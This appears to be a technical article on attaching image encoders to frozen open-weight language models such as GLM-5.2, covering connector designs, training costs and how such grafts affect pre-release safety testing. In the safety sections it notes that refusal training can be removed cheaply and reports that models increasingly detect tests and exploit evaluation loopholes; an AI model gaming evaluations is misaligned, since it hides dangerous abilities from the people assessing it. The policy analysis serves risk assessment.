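# Adding Vision, Audio and Sensor Input to Open-Weight Language Models: Cost, Safety and Release Policy

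## The basics of adding a new input to a released model

On 16 June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai published the parameters of GLM-5.2, a large language model that accepts only text, as Willison noted in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (2026). Within about five weeks an outside firm, Baseten, had published a version that also reads images. Baseten's *GLM 5.2 With Vision* describes how the firm trained a small add-on and left the original model unchanged. According to Baseten's model card, *GLM-5.2-Vision (FP8)*, neither Z.ai nor Moonshot AI, the company whose image component Baseten reused, took part.

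To add a new kind of input to a released language model, someone takes a separate network that already processes images, sound or sensor readings and trains a small component to connect the two. Researchers worked out this method between 2021 and 2023, and it works for many models and many kinds of input. It matters more now because the available models are much stronger. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) says the ability gap between downloadable models and the best closed ones has narrowed considerably.

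### What open weights allow

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training that determine which output follows from which input. A developer can keep them on its own servers and sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive responses. Or it can post the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. People often call such models "open source", but most releases leave out the training data and the training process, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI. The missing data hardly matters for adding an input, because the weights are enough.

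In 2024 the NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, listed the consequences of releasing a model's weights. Users can customise the model in ways the developer never planned and run it on their own hardware without sending data to anyone. The developer can no longer see what they do with it or stop them. An API operator, by contrast, can monitor requests, limit their rate and block a user at any time, as *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) explains. A developer can release a closed model later but cannot reverse a release, because taking a file down from a website does little once copies exist. The French company Mistral AI, for example, released one of its models over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which no single party controls distribution.

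Attaching an image component depends on having the model's weights, because the builder needs to insert numbers inside the model, just after the step that converts text into numbers, and calculate how a small change in them would alter the output. Both are routine with the weights on one's own machine, but an ordinary text API accepts only a string of characters and allows neither. A customer who has only the API can still use a separate model to describe the picture in words and give that description to the language model, but any visual information missing from the description is lost.

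Far fewer people can modify a large open-weight model than can download it. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish release (the file is available) from access (a person can actually use it). They estimated in early 2025 that running DeepSeek v3, a large open-weight model, took eight Nvidia H200 processors at about $32,000 each, or $256,000 before the cost of servers. Baseten's main build of GLM-5.2 with vision needs eight H200s or eight processors of a newer type. Renting greatly lowers the entry price, but the number of people able to modify a model of this size remains small compared with the number able to download it. However, one competent team can modify the model and post the result for everyone else to build on. Tse and colleagues make the same point about safeguards, which a user with few resources need not remove personally if a professional team has already released a version without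 them.

### How a text model can take an image

A language model works on numbers, so text must first be converted into them. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models* (Tsimpoukelli, Menick et al., 2021) used a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, a list of numbers called an embedding, which is learned in training. In GLM-5.2, each embedding has 6,144 numbers. A ten-token sentence therefore enters the main body of the network, a transformer, as ten vectors in order. The transformer uses them to compute a score for every possible next token. The system picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process.

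In symbols, write $t_1, \dots, t_{l-1}$ for the embeddings of the text so far and $f_\theta$ for the transformer with weights $\theta$. The scores for the next token are

$$f_\theta(t_1, t_2, \dots, t_{l-1}).$$

The vocabulary look-up happens only at the entrance. From there on the transformer handles vectors, and nothing in its arithmetic depends on whether a vector came out of the look-up table. Any vector of the right length will go through. So if some other network turns a picture into vectors $i_1, \dots, i_n$ of that length, the same unchanged function can take them along with the text:

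$$f_\theta(i_1, \dots, i_n, t_1, \dots, t_{l-1}).$$

The model can process any vector of 6,144 numbers, but a random one would produce nonsense. Training on text has taught the model to respond sensibly to vectors that resemble those of words and their combinations, so the task is to convert a picture into vectors that the model can already use.

Take a photograph of a dog on a beach, with the question "What animal is this?" An *encoder*, a network that someone has already trained on images, divides the photograph into small squares and computes vectors that describe them. One widely used encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14, yields 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers each for a small image. These carry information about fur, sand and outlines, but they are the wrong length for the language model and follow the encoder's own conventions. A *connector* converts them. (Engineers also call it a projector, an adapter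 or an aligner.) In its simplest form it is a single matrix $W$, as in the system that Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built in *Visual Instruction Tuning*:

$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v,$$

where $Z_v$ stands for the encoder's vectors and $H_v$ for the converted ones, which now have the length of word embeddings. The converted vectors go in next to the embeddings of "What animal is this?", and the *backbone*, the released language model, computes the next token exactly as it would for text. If the connector is any good, the answer is a dog.

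To train a connector, the builder feeds in pictures with known captions or answers, measures how much probability the backbone gives to the right words, and adjusts $W$ to raise it. The calculation runs back through the backbone but leaves its weights unchanged, so the backbone is called *frozen*. Some builders also change the backbone's weights, which is called *backbone tuning*. In either case, the result is a *graft* if someone other than the backbone's developer joins the parts. Encoders for speech or heart recordings also produce vectors, which a connector can convert too.

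### From Frozen to LLaVA

Frozen, a system built by Tsimpoukelli and colleagues at DeepMind, showed that a language model could answer questions about images without any change to its weights. The team kept a 7-billion-parameter language model fixed and trained a vision encoder to turn each image into just two vectors that the model took as input. On VQAv2, a test of questions about photographs, Frozen scored 29.5% with no examples and 38.2% with four examples in the prompt. When the team also trained the language model's weights, the score with no examples fell to 24.0%, which they attributed to having little captioned-image data compared with the text used to train the original model. However, a control version trained on blacked-out images scored 26.2%, so most of Frozen's 29.5% came from plausible guessing rather than from the images.

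A year later, *Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022), also from DeepMind, showed that a frozen vision model and a frozen language model could be combined to beat specialised systems. Given 32 examples per task, it passed the best fine-tuned competitors on 6 of 16 tests. The approach was expensive because the team inserted new layers between the language model's existing ones and trained about 10 billion parameters on over 2 billion pairs of images and text. They did not release the model.

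In *BLIP-2*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) reduced the training required by connecting two off-the-shelf models with a small bridge, and showed that it could do better than Flamingo's more elaborate one. The bridge had 188 million parameters, one fifty-fourth of the number DeepMind had trained for Flamingo, and BLIP-2 scored 65.0% on VQAv2 against Flamingo's 56.3%. Training the largest version took less than nine days on one machine with 16 processors. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a recent overview of the field, presents this design as a template in which the large networks stay frozen and only the part between them is trained. BLIP-2 did lose to Flamingo on a test that requires outside knowledge, 45.9% to 50.6%, and Li and colleagues suspected that Flamingo's much larger language model contained more knowledge. They also found that a stronger language model generally improved the results.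 If that holds, the same method will give better results each time someone releases a stronger language model, without new ideas on the vision side.

Liu and colleagues then showed with LLaVA that a single matrix could serve as the connector for a capable image chatbot. In the first stage of training, they adjusted only the matrix, on 595,000 captioned images. In the second, they adjusted the matrix and the language model together, on 158,000 examples of instructions and answers generated with a text-only version of GPT-4. They published the data, the code and the model. The second stage is backbone tuning, so LLaVA's language model is no longer the one its developers released, even for plain text input, whereas BLIP-2 leaves its language model unchanged. This difference matters for whether the developer's safety tests still apply.

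### What a safety evaluation before release measures

Before publishing a powerful model, a developer will usually test what harm it could do. Some of the tests in this pre-release safety evaluation measure refusal. Testers send harmful requests, such as requests for instructions to make a nerve agent, and count the share that the model answers, called the *attack success rate*. Capability tests measure whether the model, with its refusals out of the way, has the knowledge and reasoning to make a real difference to a person attempting the harm. A model can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other. A weak model may be harmless even if it answers every request, while a strong model that refuses them all is safe only as long as the refusals last.

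Behind an API, stronger safeguards can make up for a more dangerous capability. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Releasing the weights removes much of this protection, because the developer can no longer monitor use or cut off a user. The one safeguard that remains is the model's training to refuse, which Tse and colleagues note can be undone with a small number of harmful training examples. They therefore want developers to judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced outsider could get out of it, and to consider a range of modified versions rather than only the one they tested.

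A graft is one of those versions, and it affects the two kinds of test differently. Refusal training on a text-only model uses text, so it is an open question whether the model will still refuse when the same request arrives inside a picture, even if the backbone's weights are unchanged. On capability tests, a text-only model may fail a task because it requires looking at something, such as a photograph of a failed experiment. The low score is accurate for the model as tested but may not be for the model with an encoder attached. The tests were already getting harder to trust. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before deployment.

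### What a text-only release decides

A developer that is unsure of its tests can use *staged access*, which means releasing a model or an ability in steps, to more people or with fewer controls over time. According to the NTIA, this allows time for safety research and means that people can discover risks at one stage before the next begins. Z.ai staged the release of GLM-5.3, giving vetted security partners access first and publishing the downloadable weights last.

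Holding back an input could be a stage of this kind, with text released first and images later. Z.ai's 2026 releases followed that order, whatever the reason. When GLM-5.2 came out, the company's separate vision model was not open-weight, as Willison noted then. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, added visual understanding in GLM-5.4, which it offered through a subscription service in November, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026). Baseten had released its graft four months earlier.

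*Capability diffusion* is the spread of an ability from those who first had it to others, by release, copying or modification. A staged plan assumes that the developer sets the pace of this spread. Here the language ability came from Z.ai and the image encoder from Moonshot AI, and neither company released the combination. Moonshot alone could not have prevented image input from being added to Z.ai's model, because a separate community project, *GLM-5.2-VL (vLLM edition)*, attached an encoder from the Gemma-4 model to the same backbone.

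*Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for releasing open-weight models in tiers, with each decision tied to "concrete, testable safety criteria". That seems right, but a developer's tests of a text-only model don't cover the vision that some users will soon add. If outsiders can add it cheaply, a decision to release a text-only model may in effect be a decision to release one that can process images. How serious this is depends on how well cheaply added vision works and how many of the original test results still hold once it is added.

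## How an encoder is connected to a frozen language model

A graft's effect on a model depends on which numbers it changes and where it adds new ones. Baseten's GLM-5.2 graft is a useful example because the firm published the layer sizes and the weights. Its researchers later published *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (Lee, O'Neill and colleagues, October 2026), which sets out the mathematics and reports the same work on several other models.

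### From pixels to the prompt

Baseten's encoder is MoonViT, which Moonshot AI made for its Kimi K2.6 model by continuing to train an older Google encoder. It has 27 layers and a little over 400 million parameters. MoonViT cuts a picture into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and computes a vector of 1,152 numbers for each patch. If the photograph of the dog on the beach is 448 pixels wide and 392 high, it is cut into 32 columns and 28 rows, or 896 patches. The encoder's layers pass information between patches, so the vector for a patch on the dog's ear also depends on the rest of the picture.

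If every patch went into the language model separately, this small photograph would take up 896 positions in the prompt. To reduce that number, the graft joins the four vectors of each two-by-two block of patches end to end into one vector of 4 × 1,152 = 4,608 numbers. This keeps all the original numbers and leaves 224 vectors, each covering 28 by 28 pixels. A larger picture yields more vectors, up to a limit of 4,096.

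The connector then converts each merged vector into one that GLM-5.2 can take as input. Write $u$ for a merged vector after normalisation, which brings the encoder's numbers to a common scale. The connector computes

$$i = W_2\,\mathrm{GELU}(W_1 u + b_1) + b_2,$$

where $W_1$ is a matrix of 4,608 by 4,608 numbers, $W_2$ turns 4,608 numbers into the 6,144 of a GLM-5.2 embedding, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are lists of constants. GELU is a curve that acts on each number separately. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and moves large negative ones close to zero. Without that bend in the middle, the two matrices would multiply out to a single matrix and the extra layer would add nothing. The connector handles each merged vector on its own, so it never compares one part of the picture with another. The encoder has to do that beforehand or the backbone afterwards.

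These sizes match the 49.5 million parameters that Baseten's model card reports for the connector. The first matrix has 4,608 × 4,608 = 21,233,664 parameters and the second has 4,608 × 6,144 = 28,311,552, for a total of 49,545,216. The constants and the normalisation step add only thousands more. The reported count works only if patches are merged before the first matrix. The model card's summary of the layers as 1,152 to 4,608 to 6,144 might suggest that this matrix takes in a single patch, but the total would then be about 33.6 million. The connector has about 0.0067% as many parameters as the 744-billion-parameter backbone.

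To put the vectors into the prompt, the serving software writes a start-of-image marker, 224 copies of a placeholder token and an end-of-image marker. The model's look-up table gives each placeholder an embedding, as it would for any token, and the software then overwrites those 224 embeddings with the connector's output. The community graft *GLM-5.2-VL (vLLM edition)* does the same with a different encoder. According to its instructions, users have to change a setting because GLM-5.2's chat template, the script that formats a conversation for the model, otherwise replaces an attached image with a notice that the model can't see images.

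The position of the image vectors in the prompt, and the direction in which they can use one another, seem to matter little. Each position in a language model can normally use only the positions before it, which suits text better than pictures. Lee and colleagues tried letting each image vector use the ones after it as well, and tried moving the image vectors to the front of the prompt. They tested the four combinations on a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 family, running each only once. Training times differed, but all four scored between 32.5% and 33.6% on MMMU-Pro, a test of college-level questions with images.

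### What the training measures

Developers train language models to predict the next token, and a graft uses the same measure. The probability of a whole answer is a product, as Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, set out for text in general: the probability of its first token, times that of its second token given the first, and so on. With logarithms the product becomes a sum. For a picture $x$, a question $q$ and an answer with tokens $a_1, \dots, a_T$,

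$$\log p(a \mid x, q) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(a_t \mid i_1, \dots, i_n, q, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the backbone's weights, as before, and $i_1, \dots, i_n$ are the connector's output vectors, which depend on its own weights $\phi$. Training adjusts $\phi$ alone to reduce the average over $N$ examples:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \log p(a^{(k)} \mid x^{(k)}, q^{(k)}).$$

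If the model gives the answer token "dog" a probability of 10%, that token adds 2.30 to the loss for its example. At 90%, it adds 0.11. The loss adds up these values for the answer tokens only. It leaves out the question tokens, and it leaves out the image vectors because they don't correspond to any words in the vocabulary that the model could predict.

### Why a frozen backbone still takes up memory

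The connector sits at the front of the model and the loss comes out at the back. To find out whether a number in $W_1$ should go up or down, the training software has to work out how a small change in it would travel through all 78 layers of GLM-5.2 and alter the answer. By the chain rule of calculus,

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \phi} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_{78}} \cdot \frac{\partial h_{78}}{\partial h_{77}} \cdots \frac{\partial h_{1}}{\partial i} \cdot \frac{\partial i}{\partial \phi},$$

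where $h_k$ is the output of layer $k$. Every factor but the last belongs to the backbone or the loss.

Freezing the language model saves a lot of memory during training. Adam, the most common training method, stores three numbers for every trainable parameter: its gradient and two running averages (*Make Pre-trained Model Reversible*, 2023). At four bytes each, these numbers take up about 0.6 gigabytes for Baseten's connector, but would take up nearly 9 terabytes for all 744 billion parameters of the backbone.

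Freezing saves much less memory on activations, the intermediate results that the software computes on the forward pass and needs again on the backward pass. *Reducing Fine-Tuning Memory Overhead by Approximate and Memory-Sharing Backpropagation* (2024) notes that the software need not keep the input to a frozen matrix, because the matrix's derivative is the same whatever the input was. The software does have to store something for normalisation and for nonlinear functions like GELU, whose derivatives depend on the input. *LST* (2022) puts the possible saving at half at most, because freezing removes only the activations used to update the weights, and those used to apply the chain rule take up roughly as much memory. Measured savings can be smaller. In *Make Pre-trained Model Reversible*, methods that trained under 1% of a small model's parameters still used over 75% of the activation memory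 of full training.

Memory use in training depends on where the trainable part sits as well as on its size. Only operations downstream of something trainable use activation memory, according to *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026). A frozen encoder is upstream of the connector, so it needs almost none. *VectraYX-Vision-1B* (2026), which describes a small model for reading cybersecurity screenshots, reports that freezing the encoder halved activation memory. The saving would be far smaller for GLM-5.2, because nearly all the computation happens in the backbone, which is entirely downstream of the connector. Prompt tuning, which trains a few artificial vectors at the start of a text model's input, has the same problem because it still needs a gradient for every operation in the backbone, as *Time-, Memory- and Parameter-Efficient Visual Adaptation* (2024) points out.

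The backbone's weights have to be in memory along with the activations. Baseten's 8-bit build of GLM-5.2 takes about 757 gigabytes. Eight H200 processors with 141 gigabytes each hold 1,128 gigabytes, which would leave about 370 for everything else. GLM-5.2 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks, about 40 billion parameters at a time. This reduces computation but not storage, since different tokens use different sub-networks.

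A builder with less memory can recompute activations instead of storing them, which slows training, or shrink the backbone during training. The developer of *fable-glm-vision*, an independent attempt to repeat Baseten's work, shrank the backbone by compressing GLM-5.2 to about four bits per parameter and keeping 32 of every 256 sub-networks. Lee and colleagues report that all the experiments in their paper, on seven backbones, took about 4,800 processor-hours on Nvidia's H100, 940 on the H200 and 120 on the newer B200, excluding preliminary and failed runs.

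### Baseten's GLM-5.2 run

In the July run, Baseten started the connector from random weights and trained it on 66,000 publicly available images, each with a question and an answer. Training made two passes through the data in batches of 64. The loss fell suddenly around step 900, shortly before the end of the first pass. Baseten called this "grokking", a term for abrupt late improvement in training, and interpreted it as the point when the connector learned to align the image features with GLM-5.2's own representations.

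The October experiments make that reading less certain. Lee and colleagues saw a long plateau in the loss and then a sharp fall on all four Qwen3 models they tried. On the 14-billion-parameter model, the loss dropped from 0.75 to 0.50 in 27 steps. But the connector was already conveying a good deal of information during the plateau. When they withheld the images from a version saved during the plateau, the loss rose from about 0.9 to 4.0, though they checked only 16 examples. So the fall looks more like the connector sharpening information that the backbone was already using than like the backbone starting to use it.

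In the October run on GLM-5.2 itself, the loss started at 0.86 and fell smoothly, with no sudden drop. This time the researchers started from the connector that Moonshot had trained for Kimi K2.6 rather than from random numbers. They adjusted its output with a linear map and a shift, chosen to bring Kimi's word embeddings as close as possible to those of GLM-5.2 for the tokens both models share. This head start can't be the whole explanation for the smooth fall, because the Qwen3 connectors had one too and still got stuck. It is therefore hard for a builder to tell whether a run that seems to have stalled is about to succeed or is failing. *fable-glm-vision* had reached about 800 steps without a sharp drop when its developer posted it.

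After the first stage of the July run, the graft could answer questions about pictures, but it no longer wrote out a chain of reasoning first, as GLM-5.2 normally does. Baseten had kept the training answers short because long descriptions seemed to prevent the sudden fall in loss. The firm hypothesised that GLM-5.2 would have worded such descriptions differently, so the loss stayed high however well the connector conveyed the picture. But the short answers also trained the connector to produce vectors that led GLM-5.2 to answer at once. The frozen backbone could still reason. Lee and colleagues compare this induced behaviour to an instruction in the prompt, which a stronger instruction can override. In their own runs, the effect was weaker in larger models. With reasoning switched on, the smallest Qwen3 graft wrote some reasoning in 19% of its MMMU-Pro answers, and the 14-billion-parameter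 one did so in 81%.

Baseten restored the model's reasoning with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Again the firm changed only the connector. The first four batches of 512 answers contained no reasoning, and the fifth contained one answer with reasoning. After the update on that fifth batch, reasoning became more frequent, and the average reward soon began climbing towards 0.8.

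The method in the October paper shows how one answer can have so much effect. The tasks were 16,384 competition-style mathematics problems that the researchers had turned into images, so the model had to read the picture to know what to solve. It wrote eight answers to each problem, and the training judged each answer against the other seven:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $R_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards. If all eight earn the same, every $A_i$ is zero and the problem teaches nothing. If seven earn nothing and one earns something, that one gets +2.65 and the others −0.38 each, however small the reward was. In the Qwen3 runs, an answer without reasoning earned nothing even if it was correct, while a reasoned answer in the right format earned half the full reward even if it was wrong. The GLM-5.2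 run used a different mix of rewards, but a rule of this kind would turn a single reasoned answer into a strong push in one direction.

The July graft scored 55% on MMMU-Pro, which Baseten described as equivalent to Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The October version scored 56.8% with the images and 42.3% without them, a difference of 14.5 percentage points. Random guessing would give 12.2%, so GLM-5.2 evidently gets many of the answers from the wording of the questions and from its training. The same recipe also worked on the next release, GLM-5.3, which scored 62.9% with images and 41.9% without.

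Baseten also tried a photograph of Stephen Hawking. The graft named him in 26% of attempts, although the name "Hawking" appeared in neither stage of its training, so the connector can't have learned the link between face and name from its data. Presumably the encoder had learned to tell such faces apart in its own earlier training, GLM-5.2 had learned the name from text, and the connector had learned a conversion general enough to link the two. The most common wrong answers were Albert Einstein, Richard Feynman and Oppenheimer, so the vectors often seem to have conveyed "famous physicist" without specifying which one. One photograph is thin evidence for how well this works in general, but it shows that a graft can acquire an ability its builder never trained, so a list of the training data is a poor guide to what needs testing.

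### Simpler and more elaborate connectors

Other builders have copied the two-layer design. *DeepSeek V4 Flash Vision (NVFP4)*, by a480, uses the same encoder and type of connector on another mixture-of-experts model, and adjusts for how such models distribute tokens among their sub-networks.

A single linear map, as in LLaVA, is simpler still. *Encoder Winners Do Not Reliably Transfer Across VLA Backbone Scale* (2026), a comparison of image encoders for robot control, joined each encoder to a frozen model with a normalisation step and one linear layer of 0.37 to 1.58 million parameters. A connector this small is quick to train and leaves the backbone unchanged, but it can only rotate, stretch and shift the encoder's vectors. If the encoder's output contains the information the backbone needs but encodes it nonlinearly, a linear map can't extract it.

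How much training even a two-layer connector needs is an open question. Gröger, Ouerghemi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs*, found that 10% to 20% of a standard set of 558,000 captioned images gave most of the benefit of the whole set. They then built a connector with no training and no captions. It takes the average of the encoder's vectors and the main directions in which they vary, and maps these onto the average and main directions of the language model's word embeddings:

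$$W_1 = V_t\,\mathrm{diag}\!\left(\frac{\sigma_t}{\sigma_s}\right) V_s^{\top}, \qquad b_1 = \mu_t - W_1 \mu_s.$$

Here $\mu$ is an average, the columns of $V$ are the main directions and $\sigma$ is the spread along each, with $s$ for the encoder and $t$ for the language model. This connector beat the trained one in three of seven pairings of encoder and language model, and in the other four it reached 98% of the trained one's score on average. Its largest losses were on reading text in images. However, the team then trained the language model in every case, which can make up for a rough connector. A frozen language model can't adapt, so for a graft like Baseten's the method provides a better starting point, but the connector still needs training.

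BLIP-2's bridge, the Q-Former, is a small transformer with 188 million parameters. It has 32 trainable vectors, called queries, each of which gathers information from all of the encoder's output. The backbone always receives 32 vectors, however large the picture is, whereas Baseten's graft would use 224 for the small photograph of the dog. Long prompts with many images therefore take much less compute. But the builder has nearly four times as many parameters to train, and everything in the picture has to fit into those 32 vectors, which are probably enough for a caption but may be too few for a page of small print.

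Cross-attention keeps the image out of the prompt altogether. The builder inserts new layers into the backbone, and in each of them every text position looks up what it needs from the image. In the notation of *From Pixels to Prompts*, the layer computes for text position $i$

$$\mathrm{CrossAttn}(h_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \beta_{ij}\, W_V\, v_j$$

and adds the result to $h_i$, the model's current state at that position. The $v_j$ are the image vectors, $W_V$ is a trained matrix, and the weights $\beta_{ij}$ express how relevant each image vector is to that piece of text. DeepMind's Flamingo worked this way.

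Cross-attention uses less memory because the image vectors never pass through the backbone's own layers. *CASA* (Böhle, Royer and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on a language model with 2 billion parameters and found that cross-attention cut training memory by almost half. When captioning a video stream, the model with cross-attention needed about a fifth of the memory and handled 6.8 frames per second instead of 1.2. Earlier cross-attention models were clearly worse at reading documents and charts, but with identical training the gap shrank to a few percent on most tests. Some of the remaining gap may be inherent in the design, since the backbone's layers do not refine the image vectors, and in the basic version the text can look only at the latest image.

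It is unclear how far this applies to grafts, because Böhle and colleagues also trained the 2-billion-parameter backbone, and the frozen model in their other main experiment could already process images. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731-Vision*, from umans-ai, adds cross-attention layers to a frozen text-only backbone, which is the case that matters here. These layers switch on only for requests with an image, so text requests follow the original path through the model. Its makers describe it as a starting point for further training. Such a graft is harder to run than Baseten's because the extra layers change the network's structure, not just its input.

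### Training the backbone as well

LoRA is a form of backbone tuning that trains few parameters. The builder adds two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, alongside a frozen matrix $W$, so that the layer computes $Wx + BAx$, and trains only $A$ and $B$. This lets the language model adapt to the new vectors, so the connector does not have to do all the adapting, but it can damage the model's existing abilities.

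*Projector Is All You Train* (Iskandar, Selvan and Victoroff, 2026) measured both effects. It connected an encoder for three-dimensional shapes to three language models and gave each run 16 hours on one processor, training either the connector alone or the connector together with LoRA inserts. Training the connector alone was about twice as fast. With Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only model from Meta, it processed 433,000 examples, compared with 201,000 when LoRA was included. Connector-only training usually gave better results on one set of objects, but LoRA did clearly better with the smallest model on another, ending at 71.0% against 60.9%.

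The effect on text varied much more between models. After LoRA training, Llama's score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 87.0% to 0.6%, and its score on a programming test fell from 64.0% to zero, because it had largely lost the ability to write coherent open-ended answers or follow instructions. Qwen3.5-9B kept its mathematics score of 92.3% but dropped from 83.6% to 67.8% on a test of following instructions. The team trained Llama's inserts at ten times the learning rate used for the Qwen models, which may explain part of the difference, and a lower rate might have done less harm. Training only the connector avoids this risk for text requests, whatever the settings.

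When Iskandar and colleagues removed the inserts but kept the connector trained with them, the shape scores generally fell below those of connectors trained alone, because the connector and inserts had adapted to each other.

However, *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) observes that freezing a text-only backbone seems to limit its understanding of other inputs. The paper covers models that turn text, images and sound into vectors for search, and it notes that many of the strongest models of this type train the backbone too. Search is a different task from answering questions, but these observations suggest that builders who want the best possible vision will be tempted to change the backbone.

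### Learning from the backbone's own answers

Baseten's difficulty with long descriptions points to another option, which is to change the training targets. The builder gives the frozen backbone a description $c$ of the picture in words, along with the question, and records how it answers. The connector then learns to make the backbone respond to the image vectors as it responded to the description. This is a form of distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's output, except that here the backbone serves as both. The loss can compare the full set of next-token probabilities at each step:

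$$\sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid c, q, a_{<t}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid i_1, \dots, i_n, q, a_{<t})\big).$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are the same. The training targets are in the backbone's own style and can include its reasoning, so training doesn't push the connector to suppress that reasoning.

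The weakness is that the connector learns only what the description contains. If the description mentions a dog but not its collar, training does not reward the connector for conveying the collar, and any mistake in the description becomes part of the target. Ultravox, a family of speech grafts, uses a loss of this kind, and the weakness hardly matters for speech when only the meaning of the words is needed, because a transcript contains nearly all of it. No caption describes a photograph that completely. As a compromise, the questions and answers in Baseten's October data were written by another model, Kimi-K3, directly from the images, which captures more of each picture but in a different model's words.

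### Training on a smaller stand-in

Since the backbone accounts for most of the expense, a builder might train the encoder with a smaller model and then move it to the large one. An arbitrary small model won't work, because its embeddings follow different conventions from the large model's. In *Zero-Shot Vision Encoder Grafting via LLM Surrogates*, Yue, Singla and colleagues (2025) solved this by building the small model from part of the large one.

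The researchers first looked for layers they could remove. At each layer of Meta's Llama-70B, they converted the intermediate state into a provisional next-token prediction and measured how far it diverged from the model's final prediction. The predictions varied without a steady trend up to about layer 40 of 80, then moved steadily closer to the final one. The researchers kept the early layers and the last layer, and replaced those in between with a single layer trained to connect them. This produced a "surrogate" with 37 billion parameters. They used the surrogate to train a connector and then the image encoder, and attached both to the full model without further training.

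The transplanted encoder scored higher than one trained directly against the full frozen Llama-70B on MMBench, a broad test of image understanding, with 65.6% against 58.8%. It scored lower on VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs, with 40.0% against 47.4%. Training the whole language model gave better results than either, with 71.8% on MMBench and 53.0% on VizWiz.

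Experiments on a 3-billion-parameter Llama showed why a surrogate has to keep the full model's early layers unchanged. An encoder trained on a surrogate that kept them scored 80.1% on a test of whether particular objects are in a picture, after it was moved to the full model. When the surrogate's early layers were replaced, the score after the move was 2.7%. A third surrogate kept the early layers but had every second one retrained. The encoder did better on that surrogate itself, at 84.4%, but scored only 22.3% on the full model, because even moderate changes to the early layers had moved the surrogate away from the representations that the full model uses.

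Yue and colleagues report cutting training time by about 45%, from 34.79 hours to 19.17 on 128 processors. This saving applies to builders who go on to train the whole 70-billion-parameter model. That stage shrank from 27.88 hours to 5.56 because the encoder already fitted the model and only a fifth of the data was needed. The shorter training also protected the model's text ability. The model scored 82.5% on a general knowledge test, compared with 82.6% for the original and 79.4% after conventional training.

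A builder who keeps the backbone frozen skips that stage and gets none of this saving. The surrogate and encoder stages together took 13.61 hours, while the conventional first stage, which trains only the connector, took 7.01. The surrogate does reduce the memory such a builder needs, because a 37-billion-parameter model takes up about half the space. For GLM-5.2, half would still be some 370 billion parameters, far too many to fit on a single processor. The cut-down backbone in *fable-glm-vision* goes further by removing sub-networks and keeping the rest of the structure, but its developer has not yet shown that the connector works on the full model. Testing encoders on an unrelated small model is riskier still, because the best encoder at one size may not be the best at another, as the title of *Encoder Winners Do Not Reliably Transfer Across VLA Backbone Scale* indicates.

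## Why a small connector can be enough, and when it fails

Baseten's connector is far too small to have taught GLM-5.2 what dogs and beaches look like, so most of what the graft needs must already be in the encoder and the backbone. The usual explanation is that networks trained separately on pictures and on text learn to represent the world in similar ways, so the connector only has to convert one representation into the other.

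### A linear map between two frozen models

Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, point to a precedent in machine translation. In 2013 researchers found that a single linear map from English to Spanish word vectors could translate words outside its training data, because words in the two languages stand in similar relations to one another. Gideoni and colleagues also state exactly when such a map exists. Let $v_1, \dots, v_N$ be one model's vectors for $N$ concepts and $w_1, \dots, w_N$ another model's vectors for the same concepts. A linear map that takes every $v_i$ to $w_i$ exists if and only if, for every choice of numbers $a_i$,

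$$\sum_i a_i v_i = 0 \quad \Rightarrow \quad \sum_i a_i w_i = 0.$$

So if "zebra" equals "horse" plus "stripes" in the image model, the same sum has to hold in the text model.

Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022), in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, tried this on real models. They froze GPT-J, a text model with 6 billion parameters, and trained a separate linear map into it from each of three frozen image encoders. The encoders differed in how much language their training had used. CLIP had learned from full captions, NF-ResNet from object labels, and BEIT only from filling in hidden parts of pictures. The table shows how closely the generated captions matched human ones, the share of animal pictures whose caption named the right animal, and accuracy on questions about photographs, given four examples in the prompt.

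| Encoder | Caption score | Animal named | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 54.9 | 59% | 40.3% |
| NF-ResNet | 36.2 | 43% | 39.2% |
| BEIT | 22.3 | 13% | 31.7% |
| NF-ResNet with random weights | 4.8 | 0.4% | 37.4% |
| No image | – | – | 37.0% |

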